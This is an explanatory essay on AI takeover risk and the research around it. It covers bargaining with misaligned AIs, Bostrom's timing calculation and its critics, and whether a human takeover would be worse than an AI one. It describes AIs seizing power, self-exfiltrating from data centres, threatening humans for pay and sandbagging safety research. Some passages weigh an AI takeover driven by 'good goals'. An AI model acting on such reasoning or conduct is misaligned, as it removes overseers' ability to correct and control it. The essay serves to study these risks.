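The danger of a cooperation deal depends mainly on what the AI receives and when. A few dollars, or even a few million, would add little to the power of AIs that were already running companies and advising governments. Forethought compares paying them to a dictator giving his generals expensive wine, which doesn't help them stage a coup but may make them less inclined to. Giving an AI a fifth of the world's resources could help it seize the rest, so humans should postpone large transfers until they have aligned AIs strong enough to keep the recipient in check. Freedom to act without supervision is the most dangerous thing to offer, and developers should refuse the deal if an AI will accept nothing else.

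Offers could also encourage threats, because an AI that learns humans pay dangerous AIs to behave may try to look more dangerous. *Agenda* calls this a well-known problem and does not claim to solve it. The compensation proposal partly addresses it by subtracting any risk the AI created from the risk it later removed, so the AI cannot profit by causing a danger and then offering to end it.

Surrender deals carry much more risk because humans would be conceding the takeover itself. Even a standing offer to surrender under certain conditions would give an AI a reason to bring those conditions about. On the long-term view, guaranteeing humanity 1% of all resources in every takeover was worth only about as much as reducing takeover risk by 0.4 percentage points, and no surrender deal could guarantee that share.

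Evidence that an AI is misaligned is probably the most useful thing to buy from it, because humans can check the evidence immediately and pay on the spot. But the evidence lowers *p* only if somebody acts on it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that a statistical finding that a model had held back on safety research might not frighten anyone enough to delay the next model. Even the compensation proposal, which is deliberately argued as strongly as possible, includes a guess that paying AIs is 100 to 1,000 times less important than aligning them. But starting would take very little money, and a company that wants AIs to believe its offers in 2028 needs to have kept its promises for several years by then.

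## Checking whether an expectation of survival would weaken prevention

Someone who expects to survive an AI takeover might do less to prevent one. A company might build powerful AI sooner, a government might race harder against its rivals, and voters might lose interest in regulation. With *v* at 0.1, any of these could easily cancel the benefit of mitigation, because raising the chance of survival by ten percentage points does only as much good as lowering the risk of takeover by about 0.4 points.

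### The case for hurrying

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence under human control might cure most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. Much of his earlier work took the long-term view, but here he counts only people now alive and sets aside more speculative matters, such as simulations and digital minds.

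He assumes that without superintelligence people have 40 years left on average. If a launch went well, everyone's annual risk of dying would fall to about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Suppose the only choice is between launching now, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, and never launching. Launching now gives people longer lives on average if

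(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Developers could also wait while safety research makes a launch less dangerous. The table gives Bostrom's figures for how long it is best to wait if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Risk of killing everyone if launched now | All years count equally | Later years discounted by 3% a year | Discounted, and life after launch is twice as good |
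|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No wait |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

If all years count equally, these waits follow from comparing the loss and gain from each year of waiting. Each year, about 1 in 40 people die and lose their chance of a very long life, while research removes a tenth of the remaining danger. The loss and gain balance when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%, and it is best to launch at that point.

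Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to test. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for some months or a few years before using the system widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Why it matters whether survivors get the medicine

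The risk in these calculations is the risk of extinction. Bostrom adds that the highest tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence could be higher still, plausibly 100%, because some people might survive it. But this holds only if the survivors also live much longer than they would have without superintelligence. Suppose a takeover is certain, and half of all people survive it and live for another 40 years. That is an average of 20 years each, half the 40 they would have had without superintelligence. To bring the average back to 40, the survivors would have to live for 80 years after the takeover. If the AI gave them the full 1,400 years, a takeover that killed 97% of people would still raise the average slightly.

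Adding survivors to the timing calculation gives a similar result. Take a 50% chance of takeover, with research removing 10% of the risk a year and all years counting equally:

- If a takeover kills everyone, the best wait is 9.4 years.
- If half of people survive and live for another 40 years, it is 9.2 years.
- If half of people survive and live for another 1,400 years, it is 2.8 years.

Someone who expects an AI to leave people alone therefore has almost no extra reason to hurry. They would have a strong one if they also expected the AI to cure them, but an AI could easily spare people without doing anything else for them.

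A high *v* is also hard to reconcile with hurrying to build superintelligence. A reader might set *v* at 0.8 because they think an ordinary life on Earth is nearly as good as anything superintelligence could offer. That reader should not be in a rush, since people can have an ordinary life without building it. Someone who hopes for a far longer life has good reason to hurry, but for them *v* is low.

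*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deals with a risk that Bostrom allows to be treated as the expected share of people who die. One reader objected in the replies that this makes a 97% chance that everyone dies no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, which most people would find monstrous. Bostrom answered that his simplest calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that it ignores how the gains are shared. His answer is fair, but the objection still counts against using the calculation to welcome a takeover that half of humanity would survive.

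### Who the calculation leaves out

On the long-term view, a year's delay loses about one part in 10 billion of the reachable resources, so even a tiny reduction in takeover risk would justify it. The larger problem with waiting is that something else might destroy civilisation first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed that danger against the risk from AI and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

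If other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity's future, and safety research again removes 10% of the takeover risk each year, it is worth waiting until takeover risk falls below 1%. That would take about 38 years from a starting risk of 50%. Expecting to survive a takeover hardly changes this, because *v* is close to 0 on the long-term view.

Even a modest concern for future generations can greatly lengthen the wait before launch in Bostrom's timing calculation. Another reader rebuilt the calculation and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. With a starting risk of 20% and research removing 10% of the remaining risk each year, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

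Most critics on the forum LessWrong objected to counting only the welfare of people now alive. Jan Kulveit pointed out that living people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another critic argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold this ethical view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He also agreed that progress in longevity medicine or in preserving the brains of the dead would be a reason to wait longer.

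In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk. He also fears that policymakers and AI companies will use Bostrom's paper as an excuse to rush.

Kulveit similarly predicted that people would quote the paper in vague support of speeding up, and there is already some sign of this. In *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarized the paper under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The heading leaves out that the result depends on considering only people now alive.

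### Whether losing to a human would be worse

A person or small group could also use obedient AI to take over the world. The formula for the value at stake averages that possibility into the value of human control, but anyone choosing whether to prevent a human takeover or an AI takeover has to estimate the value of each separately. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad, though he presents this as a rough note.

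Davidson starts by comparing how people and AIs acquire their values. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty when they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does. Developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour, and they can watch an AI far more closely than a society can watch its members. He finds today's models kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

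Davidson also expects the humans who would seize the world to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and thinks that humans are more likely than AIs to hurt others out of sadism or revenge. A human ruler might also make disastrous mistakes that a superintelligence would avoid, for example in handling threats, although a ruler who took advice from AI could avoid them too. Davidson acknowledges that some tyrants are cruel mainly because cruelty helps them get power, and might behave better once they had it.

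His main worry on the other side is that today's chatbots may be a poor guide to future AIs. Developers will probably train future AIs mostly on automated tasks, such as software engineering, and reward them for finishing the job. Such an AI might want to use resources efficiently and avoid anything its task doesn't require. If it took over, it might do little with the universe that people would value.

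A human ruler would probably want other people around, if only to be admired or obeyed, so extinction seems less likely than under an AI. But the wish to be obeyed could itself be dangerous. One critic of Bostrom argued that if AI served the powerful, they could dominate everyone else forever. When told that nobody would need servants once machines did everything better, he answered that powerful people want to feel dominant whether or not they need the work done.

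A suffering-focused reader therefore has some reason to fear a human takeover more than an AI takeover. On the present-people view, an AI takeover is probably worse if Greenblatt is right that it would kill half of all people, since most dictators leave most of their subjects alive. On the long-term view, the comparison depends on what each ruler would do with the galaxies, and the good behavior of current models is weak evidence about that.

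### What a takeover shows about the AI's values

Davidson treats a takeover as strong evidence that an AI is not cooperative, but only moderate evidence that its goals are bad. He accepts that a takeover is strong evidence that the AI's training failed, but he distinguishes training an AI to accept human control from training it to want good things. An AI that wanted a good future and had no scruples about how it got there might take over to bring that future about.

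How much this helps depends on how strongly the two failures are correlated. Suppose 80% of AIs have good goals. If 10% of those would take over, compared with 30% of AIs with bad goals, then 57% of the AIs that took over would have good goals. If instead 1% of AIs with good goals would take over, compared with 90% of AIs with bad goals, then 4% of the AIs that took over would have good goals.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The second seems more likely if having good goals includes respecting other people's choices, because an AI with that respect would hesitate to take those choices away. Davidson's argument is still a useful warning against assuming that any human winner would be better than any AI.

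### Racing a rival, and choosing safeguards

Governments and companies often justify moving fast by saying that a rival would otherwise get there first. Expecting to survive an AI takeover makes that argument more tempting. Take a country with these invented odds:

| Choice | AI takeover | The rival wins | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Slow down | 25% | 35% | 40% |

If an AI takeover would kill everyone, it scores 0, and racing is better only if the rival's victory scores less than 0.4. If a takeover scores 0.4, as it does on the present-people view with *f* at 0.5 and *v* at 0.8, racing is better if the rival's victory scores less than 0.64. A government that scored its rival's victory at 0.5 would therefore slow down if it expected extinction, but race if it expected half of humanity to survive and live well.

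However, a score of 0.5 is very low. It means the rival's victory would be as bad as a 50% chance of everyone dying. Few people would say that about another country or company leading in AI, since that lead might not end in anyone ruling the world. Someone who scores the rival's victory at 0.8 should slow down in both cases.

Leaders may also care more about themselves than about humanity. Binder notes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be right for humanity, so spreading AI safety techniques could sometimes increase the overall risk by making a launch look safe enough to such people. A leader who expected to live comfortably under an AI would have even less reason not to launch it.

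Many safeguards reduce the risk of both AI and human takeovers, so people can support them without settling which is worse. Auditors who look for hidden goals in an AI could also find a secret loyalty to the company's chief executive. Good security makes it harder for an AI to copy itself out of a data centre and for an employee to tamper with the AI. Clear limits on what military AIs may do would restrain both the AIs and anyone planning a coup. A would-be dictator might also give an AI unusual power or switch off its safeguards, so preventing human takeovers removes one route to an AI takeover.

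Other measures lower the risk of AI takeover but raise the risk of human takeover. Merging all advanced AI development into a single project could end the race and leave more time for safety, but it would give enormous power to whoever ran the project. If it cut the risk of AI takeover by 5 percentage points and raised the risk of human takeover by the same amount, it would do good only if a human takeover were less bad than an AI takeover. Training an AI to obey its operators has a similar drawback, since a dictator would want an obedient AI. Developers could reduce this problem by also training the AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally.

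### Whether planning for defeat would cause complacency

Public support for prevention might weaken if people heard that they would probably survive a takeover. Suppose a treaty that would cut takeover risk by 20 points has a 30% chance of passing. A campaign to prepare for life after a takeover would raise the chance of survival by 10 points but make the treaty less likely to pass. With *v* at 0.1, the campaign would do more harm than good if it cut the treaty's chance to below about 28%. On the present-people view, with *v* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.5, it would do more harm than good only if it cut that chance to below about 3%.

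Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect would be, or published a survey or experiment comparing how people respond to the prospects of disempowerment and extinction. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper quoted a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. If that is typical, many people may care more about how many would die than about whether humanity would continue, and telling them that most would survive could greatly weaken their support for prevention. But the survey did not cover living under an AI, which some people might find as frightening as death.

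Another participant was sure that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. That is a guess, but a proper test would be easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read that a takeover would kill everyone, kill half of humanity, or leave everyone alive but powerless, then ask how much they would pay to prevent it and which regulations they would support.

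Even without such evidence, complacency would be a mistake. If a takeover would kill half of all people, as Greenblatt estimates, a 40% chance of one means 1.6 billion expected deaths. Christiano thinks people should try hard to avoid a takeover even if it would not kill billions. If *v* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.5, prevention should still get about two-thirds of the budget.

Matolcsi likewise warns that his proposal to bargain with AIs through simulations is no reason for complacency. If people relied on it and stopped trying to keep control, there would be fewer futures in which humans could reward AIs, and AIs would have less reason to spare anyone.

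Prevention advocates could say that everyone will die in order to prevent complacency. But if they don't believe that, they would be misleading people, and they would lose credibility if the public later learned what they thought. They could instead say that a takeover might kill billions of people and would leave the survivors with no say in their future, which is alarming enough.

Much mitigation would not need a public campaign. Governments can stockpile respirators to prepare for ordinary pandemics, and companies can test their models for spite as part of normal safety work. The risk of complacency is greatest for projects that involve asking the public to accept defeat, such as an open offer to surrender, and those already look like poor choices unless a takeover is almost certain.
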